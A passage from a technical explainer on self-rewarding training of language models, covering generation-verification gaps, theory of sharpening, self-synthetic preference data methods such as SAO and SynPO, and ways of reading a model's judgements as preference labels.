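| 72B | 41.45% | 0.28 | 8.82% | 16.99 |

On factual queries, filtering added less than a point at any model size. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model has either learnt a fact or not, so checking adds little. The sudoku results are more surprising, because checking a grid is much easier than filling it in, yet filtering helped only the largest model, whose accuracy nearly tripled to about 26%. After seeing the results, Song and colleagues suggested that most models saw plenty of worked checking of mathematics in pretraining but little checking of sudoku. Even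 if that explanation is wrong, the results show that a given model may be unable to check its answers to a task where checking is easier in principle.

The positive gaps on GSM8K and MATH also make it less likely that an inherent limit of self-judgement caused the weak mathematics gains in the original self-rewarding experiment.

### Recognising facts the model cannot recall

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), a later study, seems to contradict the result on factual queries. It found that models often recognise facts before they can produce them. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of these facts. After each pass through the data, they asked each model questions about the facts and, separately, whether proposed answers were right.

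In every model family, models learned to recognise correct answers before they could recall them. For a time, they could judge proposed answers well above chance but rarely gave the right answer themselves. The training loss did not show when this period began or ended. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. They found the same order in commercial models asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, using the amount written about each topic as a proxy for the amount of training data.

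The two studies are compatible because their candidate answers come from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates, half of which were correct, whereas a self-rewarding model has to generate its own. If it answers correctly 1% of the time, four responses will include a correct one for only about 4% of prompts. For the other prompts, being able to recognise the correct answer doesn't help. The studies also differ in how the models judged, since Davidson and colleagues let them reason first and the Natural Questions figures above come from multiple choice. This difference may explain some of the contrast.

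This suggests that a developer could sometimes exploit a factual gap by getting candidate answers from elsewhere, such as a search engine or another model, and having the original model label them.

Davidson and colleagues also trained a model on a fact, then changed the answer and trained it on the new version. When asked, the model gave the new answer, but it still accepted the old one as correct too. A judge in that state accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, like the useless judge in the worked example. In real text, too, a new fact rarely comes with an explicit statement that the old one no longer holds.

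### Training towards the model's most probable answer

Huang and colleagues give the idea of hidden knowledge a mathematical form. They call it sharpening: training that shifts a model towards the responses to which it already gives the highest self-reward. The self-reward could be a written judgement of the kind Yuan and colleagues used, but their theorems concern a simpler one, the log-probability that the starting model gives to the whole response:

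$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

A model can learn from its own probabilities because here too, checking is easier than generating. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be intractable in the worst case. The model generates text one token at a time, and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely response.

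Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's most probable response is also a good one. Using seven models and six tasks, they sampled 50 responses to each prompt and kept the most probable. This was often more accurate than greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. For one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, correct solutions to MATH problems tended to have noticeably higher probability than incorrect ones. They also fine-tuned some models on the selected responses, and these models kept much of the improvement in accuracy when generating responses normally.

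Their theory adds a condition that matches the evidence on facts. Fine-tuning on selected samples works if the starting model already gives good responses a reasonable probability, which is called coverage. Otherwise, the samples will not contain good responses. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement, but only by deliberately exploring unusual responses, which the basic self-rewarding procedure does not do.

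### What the guarantees for repeated rounds cover

Huang and colleagues analyse a single round of training. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to many rounds in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, again using the log-probability as the reward but taking it from the latest model each time. Their central quantity is the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

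where $\pi_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds and $y_t^*(x)$ is its most probable response to prompt $x$. If the model always gives its top response a probability of one half, $\kappa_t$ is 2. Larger values mean that it spreads its probability over many responses.

The first theorem concerns a single round with $n$ training examples. It counts a prompt as a failure if the trained model gives its own top response a probability of at most one half. In the worst case, whatever the algorithm, the failure rate is at least of the order of

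$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_0$ describes the starting model and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose between. A round therefore becomes unreliable when $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$. That happens easily with long responses. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to each token of its likeliest 100-token response, the whole response has a probability of about 0.000027, and $\kappa_0$ is about 38,000. Yuan and colleagues used about 5,000 prompts in their first round and still saw improvement. This does not contradict the theorem, which says only that some hard case exists, but it does show how little the bound says about an actual run. Nor would success by this definition be welcome in most writing tasks, since the model would have to give the same 100 tokens more than half the time.

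The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up, and $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top response on any prompt in any round. The starting model's condition number appears only in $B_T$, which shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome the effect of a poor starting model. If $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and $\kappa_0 = 64$, then $A$ is 10, and $B_T$ falls from 8 after one round to 2.4 after two and 0.7 after three.

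The conclusion is limited because the bound can fall by half at most, however many rounds the developer runs. Fu and colleagues include the starting model when they define $c$, so $1/c$ can never be smaller than $\kappa_0$, and $A$ is always at least as large as $B_T$. A poor starting model therefore still worsens the bound through $c$. Defining $c$ over later rounds alone would avoid this, but the theorem would then assume much of the confidence it is supposed to explain. The margin $\gamma$ is also a problem for ordinary text, where the second most probable response may differ from the top one by a comma and be almost as probable.

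Even a much tighter bound would not show that the model improves. The theorem is about how confident the model becomes in the response it scores highest, which can be wrong. Suppose a model has three possible responses to a question. Two give the right answer in different words and have a probability of 0.3 each. The third is wrong and has a probability of 0.4. With log-probability as the reward and $\beta = 1$, the exact solution for each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1.

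| Rounds | Each right wording | Wrong answer | Accuracy | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 60% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 53% | 2.13 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 39% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 17% | 1.20 |

The condition number improves every round while accuracy collapses. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit any external true preference, and say the model becomes internally consistent during this stage. But the later rounds don't introduce an external preference either. Their theorem guarantees useful learning only where a model's most probable answers are also its best ones, and developers have to test separately whether this condition holds.

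Fu and colleagues predict exponential decay, and they point out that this fits Yuan and colleagues' results, in which gains were large early on and then levelled off. The results fit a shrinking generation-verification gap equally well. The original self-rewarding procedure also used written grading instructions and judging examples filtered by human rankings. These can lead the model to favour a response to which it assigns low probability, and a theory of log-probability rewards does not cover that case.

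### Can self-judgement go beyond human feedback?

Yuan and colleagues hoped that a model whose judgement improves as it trains could eventually pass the limits of human feedback. The theory supports part of this. A model can learn to write better answers than the people who wrote its seed data, because some of its samples will be better than theirs and it may be able to identify them. In subjects where rules determine what is correct, such as sudoku or formal mathematics, the model could improve a great deal before reaching a limit, because each problem already contains all the information needed to solve it and the obstacle is computation.

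The theory does not support the idea that the judge itself keeps improving. In Huang and colleagues' account, the starting model supplies a fixed reward. In Fu and colleagues' account, the reward changes, but squaring the probabilities preserves their order, so with exact training the judge in the third round ranks the responses just as the starting model did, only with more confidence. Real training is inexact, and training on one prompt affects the model's behaviour on others, so its judgement can change. The three-point rise in agreement with human rankings that Yuan and colleagues found over two rounds may be an example. But none of these theorems shows that such changes will be improvements, and where the answer depends on facts about the world or on what people want, the missing information has to come from outside the model.

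The hope also depends on models being able to judge work that people find hard to assess. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with *TASTE*, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance, and no other model was clearly distinguishable from guessing.

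Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals used in the test, and it was among the models whose judgements Baig and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Models also did worse when both proposals answered the same prompt, which is the only kind of comparison a self-rewarding round makes. They gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on the same-prompt pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

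Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Baig and colleagues had models compare two proposals or score them one at a time, and only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning in both formats. On comparisons, its agreement rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

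The labels are also only opinions, so the benchmark, like agreement with Open Assistant's rankings, cannot show whether a model judges better than people do. The researchers may not have had time to judge well. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models also had few resources, with no web search and little reasoning. Before conferring, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Self-labelled data may be most attractive for work like this, where human labels are so unreliable, but a developer would also find it hardest to check the labels there.

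Models do much better when they can test their ideas with experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and scored them on their results. The model designed each experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the outcome to plan the next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much experimental computation as the best human attempt to reach the same score (the 95% confidence interval ran from slightly less computation to under a quarter as much). Designing experiments is a different skill from comparing proposals, so the two benchmarks do not conflict. But the model learned something new from every experiment in *TasteVal*, and a self-rewarding round has no comparable source of new information.

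## Producing prompts and responses with the same model

Once a model can judge its own answers well enough, the developer needs thousands of prompts, each with at least two responses for the model to judge. The model can produce nearly all of this material itself. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), in which the model writes the prompts, answers them and labels the answers. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes SynPO, in which the model writes the prompts and then improves its own drafts to make pairs. Both methods raised benchmark scores a lot, though longer answers account for part of SAO's gain and a stronger model's answers for much of SynPO's.

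### Where the prompts come from

The easiest option is to reuse existing prompts. UltraFeedback, a public dataset that both teams used for comparison, contains about 61,000 prompts from several earlier collections. They are free, but a developer can't easily get more or adapt them to a new subject.

Developers can also use few-shot imitation, showing a model some example prompts and asking for a new one. *Self-Instruct* (2022) began with 175 tasks that the researchers wrote, and Yuan and colleagues generated prompts in much the same way. The new prompts tend to have the same gaps as the examples, such as the shortage of reasoning tasks in Yuan and colleagues' seed data.

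Dong and colleagues instead train the model to generate prompts. They take two keywords from each of 18,000 seed prompts, add a third from an unrelated prompt, and fine-tune the model to write the original prompt from the three. The unrelated keyword teaches the model to ignore words that don't fit. Without that keyword, GPT-4 Turbo's average rating of the generated prompts fell from 8.99 to 7.92 out of 10. To generate new prompts, they take three keywords from a random paragraph of web text. "Beehive", "frost" and "insulation" might lead to a question about keeping bees through the winter.

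Personas work in a similar way, with a description of a person in place of the keywords. A model asked to write a mathematics problem for a removal driver will produce a quite different problem from one it writes for a chemist. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave models passages of web text and asked who would be likely to read, write or like each one. They then asked who might have a close relationship with each of these people, which added personas that seldom appear online, such as a child in hospital. The resulting collection, Persona Hub, has about a billion descriptions, each a sentence or two long.

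*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates prompts without examples or personas, by giving a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn in its input. The model has learnt what tends to follow this marker, so it writes a user's question. The team collected 4 million prompts this way from two Llama 3 chat models. More than half of those from the larger model were requests for information, so a developer who wants a different mix has to steer the model with further instructions.

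Yin and colleagues compared three sources by training Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter Google chat model, on about 10,000 pairs from each. Qwen2-72B, an Alibaba model, judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of prompts | Repeated prompts | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 39.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.0% | 55.8% |
| The model, without personas | 45.7% | 62.5% |
| The model, with personas | 0.7% | 72.3% |

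Without personas, the model wrote many similar prompts. Four almost identical requests to summarise *Pride and Prejudice* made up 744 of the 10,000 prompts. These repetitive prompts still led to better scores than UltraFeedback's, so repetition cannot fully explain the scores. Yin and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback includes mathematics and reasoning prompts that the model handles badly. The model's own prompts may also be closer to AlpacaEval's everyday instructions.

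Dong and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They trained Llama 3 8B separately on 20,000 prompts from each of three sources, for one round. The length-controlled win rate was 24.3% with SynPO's prompts, 23.8% with UltraFeedback's and 21.7% with Self-Instruct's. The plain win rate was about a point higher with UltraFeedback's prompts than with SynPO's. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that generated prompts can match collected ones, and weaker evidence that they are better.

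### Variety and duplicate filtering

Prompts can vary in subject and still be monotonous in form. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of persona-based prompts with two sets written by people. The persona-based prompts were less diverse on all five measures. One measure was the compression ratio, which is higher for repetitive text because it can be compressed further. The ratio was 2.84 and 3.20 for the persona-based sets, and 2.58 and 2.47 for the human-written ones.

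Kambhatla and colleagues also shortened each persona to its first few words, such as "a PR manager", and had models answer creative-writing prompts in character. The responses were about as varied as with the full descriptions. They did not test whether shortened personas work as well when models generate the prompts, but if they do, a list of occupations might work almost as well as Persona Hub.

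Whatever the source, developers usually filter out near-duplicates. *SeRL* (2025), a method for training models on limited data, discards a new prompt if its ROUGE-L score with any existing prompt exceeds 0.7. In its usual form, this score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the two prompts in words and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The two commonest *Pride and Prejudice* prompts have 27 and 24 words and share 24, so they score 0.94 and the filter would remove one. "What happens between Darcy and Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*?" asks for much the same thing, but scores only 0.16 against the longer prompt and would pass.

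Comparing embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, can catch paraphrases like this. Ge and colleagues filtered personas by shared words and by embeddings, removing any with a similarity above 0.9. They suggest a threshold as low as 0.5 for developers who need fewer personas but more variety. *SeRL* also removes prompts under 3 words or over 150, and those containing words such as "image" or "plot", which usually refer to something a text model cannot see or produce.

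### Temperature and the number of responses

Responses need variety for a different reason: two responses to the same prompt have to differ enough for one to be better. The main control is the sampling temperature $T$. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, it picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 91% and 9% at 0.6, and 72% and 28% at 1.5. Near zero, the model always picks the likelier token, so every response to a prompt is the same and there is nothing to compare. At very high temperatures the text becomes incoherent, and the model learns from the pairs to avoid mistakes it would rarely make in normal use.

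Yin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for both prompts and responses, and Dong and colleagues used 0.7. A higher temperature would probably have reduced the 45.7% repetition among prompts without personas. But Ge and colleagues argue that sampling alone usually adds only limited variety, so they change the instructions instead.

Sampling more responses widens the gap between the best and the worst. If quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the expected gap is 1.13 for two responses, 2.06 for four and 2.85 for eight. The returns diminish, and they diminish faster with an unreliable judge, because the judge is more likely to have overrated the top-scoring response when there are more responses to choose from. SAO uses two responses per prompt, half as many as the original self-rewarding procedure. Yin and colleagues expect that more responses might help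 but did not test this.

Changing the sampling settings is unlikely to make a model write like a range of people. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that models' responses were on average about three times as long as human ones, and that their vocabulary grew much more slowly as the amount of text increased.

### Self-Alignment Optimization

SAO generates fully synthetic preference data with a single model. Yin and colleagues draw personas at random from Persona Hub, and the model writes one specific request that each person might make. It then writes two responses to each request, compares them for relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity, and picks the better one. The default dataset has 60,000 pairs.

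For the persona of a newly hired general counsel at TurpCo Industries, the model wrote a request for a report on the legal risks the company might face in the next year. One response began with data privacy. The other was a letter that began with environmental rules for the company's manufacturing, although nothing in the prompt indicates that it manufactures anything. The model chose the letter as the better response. No judge could have known which risks applied, so the label can reflect little more than how thorough and well presented each response seemed.

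Yin and colleagues train on the pairs with SimPO (simple preference optimisation), a relative of DPO with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. DPO's implicit reward adds up changes in log-probability over the whole response, so a long response can build up a large reward from many small changes. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token instead. It also asks for the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a target margin $\gamma$.

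Yin and colleagues set $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$. If the chosen response averages −0.5 nats per token and the rejected one −0.6, their rewards are −5 and −6. The gap of 1 is 2 below the target $\gamma$, and the loss is about 2.13. To meet the target, the averages would have to differ by 0.3 nats. SimPO has no reference model, which saves memory but means nothing in the loss keeps the model close to its starting point.

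The main results, with GPT-4 models as the judge on the first three benchmarks, are below.

| Measure | Gemma-2-9B-it | With SAO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 51.1% | 69.2% | 22.9% | 33.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, plain win rate | 38.1% | 66.0% | 22.6% | 39.0% |
| Arena-Hard | 40.8% | 54.3% | 20.6% | 28.1% |
| MT-Bench | 8.41 | 8.66 | 7.84 | 7.84 |
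| Average of six standard benchmarks | 74.28 | 74.41 | 68.19 | 68.20 |

Another version of Gemma, trained with SimPO on UltraFeedback and external labels, reached a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, only slightly higher than SAO's. But its average on the standard benchmarks fell to 70.38, mainly because of a 15-point drop on HellaSwag. With SAO, Gemma's average held steady, though individual scores changed, including a two-point loss on GSM8K and a 2.6-point gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

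SAO did not help every model. On AlpacaEval 2, with Qwen2-72B as the judge, the length-controlled win rate of Gemma-2-2B-it rose from 38.1% to 46.2%, while that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 21.9% to 20.1%. Yin and colleagues suspect that weaker models cannot judge well enough. The Gemma model is the smaller of the two, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. This is another reason to measure how well a model judges before training on its judgements.

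### What the gains depend on

Yin and colleagues investigated SAO further with Gemma-2-9B-it, using Qwen2-72B as the judge and mostly 10,000 pairs. Training on 10,000 pairs raised the plain win rate from 39.3% to 74.1%, but with 60,000 pairs it was only 71.6%. They describe performance as saturating at about 10,000 pairs, though the length-controlled win rate rose from 70.3% with 10,000 pairs to 76.0% with 60,000, so the extra data may still have been useful. A second round starting from the model trained on 10,000 pairs raised the plain win rate to 86.5% but the length-controlled rate only to 74.1%.

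The training method made a large difference. On the same pairs, DPO reached a plain win rate of 49.8%, compared with 67.3% for ORPO and 74.0% for SimPO, neither of which uses a reference model. Yin and colleagues credit SimPO's length normalisation, which they think suits their long responses. However, they give no length-controlled results for this comparison and do not say how they tuned DPO, so the gap may overstate SimPO's advantage.

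With random labels, the win rate fell to 8.8%, below the untrained model's 39.3%. SAO's gains therefore come from the labels, not just from further training on the model's own text. The damage is probably worse under SimPO than under DPO. When two responses have the same average log-probability, SimPO's target margin of 3 gives the pair a gradient weight of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a pair at the start of DPO. Random labels then cause large updates in arbitrary directions, and SimPO has no reference model to limit them.

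### Are the model's own labels better than GPT-4o's?

Yin and colleagues also had other models label the same pairs of responses. ArmoRM is a separate reward model built on Llama 3.

| Labels from | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.5% | 39.3% |
| ArmoRM | – | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 63.4% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| Gemma itself | 70.3% | 74.0% |

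They conclude that self-labels significantly outperform all the alternatives. This is true of the plain win rate, but after length control, GPT-4o-mini's labels are ahead by 1.3 points. The standard deviation of these win rates is about 1.6 points, so the two are effectively tied. Gemma's labels beat GPT-4o's on both measures, but so do those of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and generally weaker model. A labeller's general ability is evidently a poor guide to how useful its labels are here.

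The three labellers chose responses of almost equal quality, averaging 9.58 out of 10 for Gemma, 9.55 for GPT-4o-mini and 9.52 for GPT-4o. The labellers may therefore differ mostly in small, consistent preferences, such as a preference for longer answers, which add up over 10,000 pairs. Before training, Gemma's plain win rate was 17 percentage points below its length-controlled win rate. After training on its own labels, it was 4 points above, which suggests that its answers had become much longer. After training on GPT-4o's labels, it was still 11 points below.

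Yin and colleagues illustrate the improvement with an example in which the trained model's answer looks more thorough but is not clearly more accurate. Asked for famous actors who started on Broadway, the original Gemma named 10, with a detail or two about each. The trained model named 33, mostly in groups with a shared description. It listed Emma Stone and Scarlett Johansson among those who made their mark on Broadway before succeeding in film, but both were film stars first. The original answer also had mistakes, such as crediting Meryl Streep with a Tony award she never won.

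To separate the effects of writing and judging, Yin and colleagues used either Gemma or Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write the responses, and either model to label the pairs. In every case, they trained Gemma on prompts that Gemma had written.

| Responses from | Labels from | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemma | 70.3% | 74.1% |
| Llama | Gemma | 67.3% | 72.7% |
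| Gemma | Llama | 58.4% | 34.4% |
| Llama | Llama | 59.3% | 34.4% |

Changing the judge moved the length-controlled win rate by 8 to 12 points, while changing the model that wrote the responses moved it by at most 3. A developer with a limited budget should therefore prioritise the choice of judge over the choice of writer. But the experiment covers only two models of similar size, and the choice of writer might matter more if one were much weaker. The plain win rates differ by almost 40 points between judges, so response length probably exaggerates the effect here too.

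Three other language models also judged the final answers. All three favoured the self-labelled Gemma over the original, by 27 to 33 points on the plain win rate but only 4 to 11 after controlling for length. The improvement is therefore not specific to one judge, although all the judges were language models and may share the same biases.

### SynPO and its refined responses

SynPO has the model revise a draft response and labels the revision as the preferred one, on the assumption that the model can improve the draft. No judge has to choose between them. Dong and colleagues started with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models that had received basic supervised fine-tuning. As seed data, they used 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

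Each round has four steps:

1. The current model answers the seed prompts, and Dong and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the starting model to rewrite those answers into GPT-4 Turbo's. This copy is the response improver.
2. The current model answers about 50,000 new prompts from the generator, and the improver rewrites its answers.
3. The rewritten answer becomes the chosen response, and the starting model's own answer to the same prompt becomes the rejected one. A small reward model scores both, and the pair stays only if the chosen response is clearly ahead.
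4. Dong and colleagues add 10,000 pairs to those from earlier rounds and train the starting model again with SimPO.

In the first round, the starting model generates both the draft and the rejected response. In later rounds, the drafts improve but the rejected responses still come from the starting model, so the gap in quality should widen.

Dong and colleagues compared SynPO with their own version of self-rewarding, which used the same seed data and 16,000 judging examples from GPT-4 Turbo. The figures below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

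| Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynPO, Mistral | 6.6% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% | 34.0% |
| Self-rewarding, Mistral | 6.6% | 19.5% | 22.4% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| SynPO, Llama 3 | 5.4% | 10.6% | 23.4% | 28.6% | 32.1% |
| Self-rewarding, Llama 3 | 5.4% | 20.1% | 21.7% | 22.4% | 24.8% |

SynPO started behind but finished 7 to 8 points ahead. On Arena-Hard, it raised Llama 3's score from 2.7% to 32.5% in three rounds, and the score then fell slightly in the fourth.

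Much of this gain comes from GPT-4 Turbo. Ordinary fine-tuning on its 18,000 answers raised Llama 3 from 5.4% to 20.1%, and a round of preference training that used those answers as the chosen responses raised it to 24.6%. SynPO's generated prompts and refinements added another 7.5 points. GPT-4 Turbo is also both the judge and the comparison model on AlpacaEval 2, which may favour a model that has learnt to write like it.

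The average on six standard benchmarks rose by 5.0 points for Llama 3 and 3.2 for Mistral, with most of the gain coming from TruthfulQA. Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 34.7 to 31.1, while Llama 3's rose from 51.9 to 55.7. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward models that filtered the pairs. For Llama 3 they used ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, and for Mistral they used a model with 0.4 billion, which was probably worse at detecting mathematical errors.

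### What still comes from outside

Yin and colleagues call SAO fully self-synthetic, and Dong and colleagues describe SynPO as training solely on synthetic data. These are fair descriptions of the preference pairs, but both methods also rely on outside information.

| Input | SAO | SynPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas for prompts | Personas that other models derived from web text | Keywords from web text |
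| Starting model | Chat model already tuned on human preferences | Base model fine-tuned on AI-generated dialogues |
| Examples of good answers | None added | 18,000 from GPT-4 Turbo |
| Labels | The model, using the researchers' criteria | A fixed rule and a reward model |

SAO's most important outside input is the starting model, rather than the personas, which suggest subjects but contain no answers. Xu and colleagues note in *Magpie* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through fine-tuning and preference training on more than 10 million data points. When that model compares two of its own responses, it applies standards it learnt partly from people. SAO has no step for teaching those standards, so a developer starting from a base model would first need seed data like Yuan and colleagues used, or a stronger model's answers, as in SynPO.

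SynPO also depends on its scorers more than its description suggests. Yin and colleagues class ArmoRM as an external reward model, which is more accurate than Dong and colleagues' description of it as Llama 3 itself, because ArmoRM's developers trained it separately to score responses. SynPO is therefore not strictly self-rewarding, even though the model under training writes the drafts and a copy of its starting version rewrites them.

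## Turning the model's judgement into preference labels

After a model writes several responses to a prompt, the developer has to decide which to label as chosen and which as rejected. Yin and colleagues found that the choice of judge affected the result more than the choice of model that wrote the responses. How the developer gets the judgement from the model can matter just as much. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a small chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on pairs of responses with known labels. The model ordered 17% of the pairs correctly when it wrote a score for each response, and 78% when the researchers compared the probability it gave to the word "Yes" for each one.

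### Four ways to read a preference

Yuan and colleagues averaged written scores over $K$ attempts (three, in their case):

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(x,y)$$

This works even with a model the developer can reach only through a commercial interface. But it is slow, because every attempt produces a paragraph of text. Ties are also common, because averaging three whole-number scores from 0 to 5 gives only 16 possible results. A program also has to find the score in the text, which fails if the model leaves it out or writes it in an unexpected form.

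A pairwise verdict asks the model which of two responses is better, A or B. Judges often lean towards one position whatever the content, so the developer asks again with the order swapped. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, average the two orders:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_A(y_1,y_2) + 1 - P_A(y_2,y_1)\big]$$

Here $P_A(y_1,y_2)$ is the probability of the answer "A" when $y_1$ comes first, rescaled so that the probabilities of "A" and "B" add up to 1. A developer who sees only the letters can keep the pairs for which the judge picks the same response in both orders and discard the rest. With some models this leaves almost no pairs. Figures in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) imply that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct picked the same response in both orders for only about 1% of equally good pairs,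 compared with about 87% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a much larger model. With more than two responses, the verdicts can also be circular, with $y_1$ beating $y_2$, $y_2$ beating $y_3$ and $y_3$ beating $y_1$.

Implicit Preference Optimization, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, asks whether a single response is good and reads the answer from the model's probabilities before it writes anything:

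$$s(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{Yes}} + p_{\text{No}}}$$

In one example, the task is to write a function that returns the $n$th Fibonacci number. A correct function scores 0.67, and one that wrongly returns 2 for the second number scores 0.35. The score is continuous, so exact ties are rare, and there is no text to parse. But the developer needs access to the model's probabilities, and the ratio means little if the model was likely to begin its answer with another word.

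The fourth method replaces the judging prompt with DPO's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, which is high for responses that training has made more probable. When the model and the reference model are identical, every response scores zero, so the method depends on earlier training. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the model from before supervised fine-tuning as the reference, so the first round's labels reflect what the model learnt from the seed data. Without a judging prompt, the developer can't tell the model to value accuracy over style. The implicit reward can also depend on response length.

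| Method | Work for four responses | Ties | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, three attempts | 12 short texts | Common | Missing or unreadable scores |
| Pairwise verdict, all pairs in both orders | 12 single letters | When the verdict changes with the order | Circular rankings |
| Probability of "Yes" | 4 passes through the model | Very rare | Neither word is likely |
| Implicit reward | 4 passes through each of two models | Very rare after some training | Sensitivity to length |

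Having few ties also has a drawback. The last two methods rank almost every pair, including pairs with no real difference in quality, and the labels for those pairs are little better than guesses.

### How much the wording matters

Yuan and colleagues compared two prompts for written scores, using their SFT baseline as the judge. The additive prompt, which they adopted, agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The other prompt, which described five levels of quality and asked the model to pick one, agreed on only 26.6%.

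Random ordering would agree about half the time. The judge's 26.6% is probably lower because it gave many pairs equal scores, which counted as failures, and not because it preferred worse responses. In training, a tie only removes a pair from the data, while a wrong label trains the model to prefer the worse response. A judge that orders 27% of pairs correctly and 9% wrongly, and ties on the rest, would produce labels that are 75% accurate. Developers should therefore count ties and errors separately when they compare prompts.

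Ties also explain much of the difference that Garg and colleagues found between written scores and the probability of "Yes". They used RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known labels, covering chat, code, mathematics and safety, and noted that the written scores were often the same for both responses.

| Model | Probability of "Yes" | Written score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 71.5% | 24.4% |
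| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 31.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o-mini scored 80.9% with pairwise verdicts, so its main weakness was the written score. On mathematics, pairwise verdicts scored 73.4%, compared with 59.5% for the probability of "Yes".

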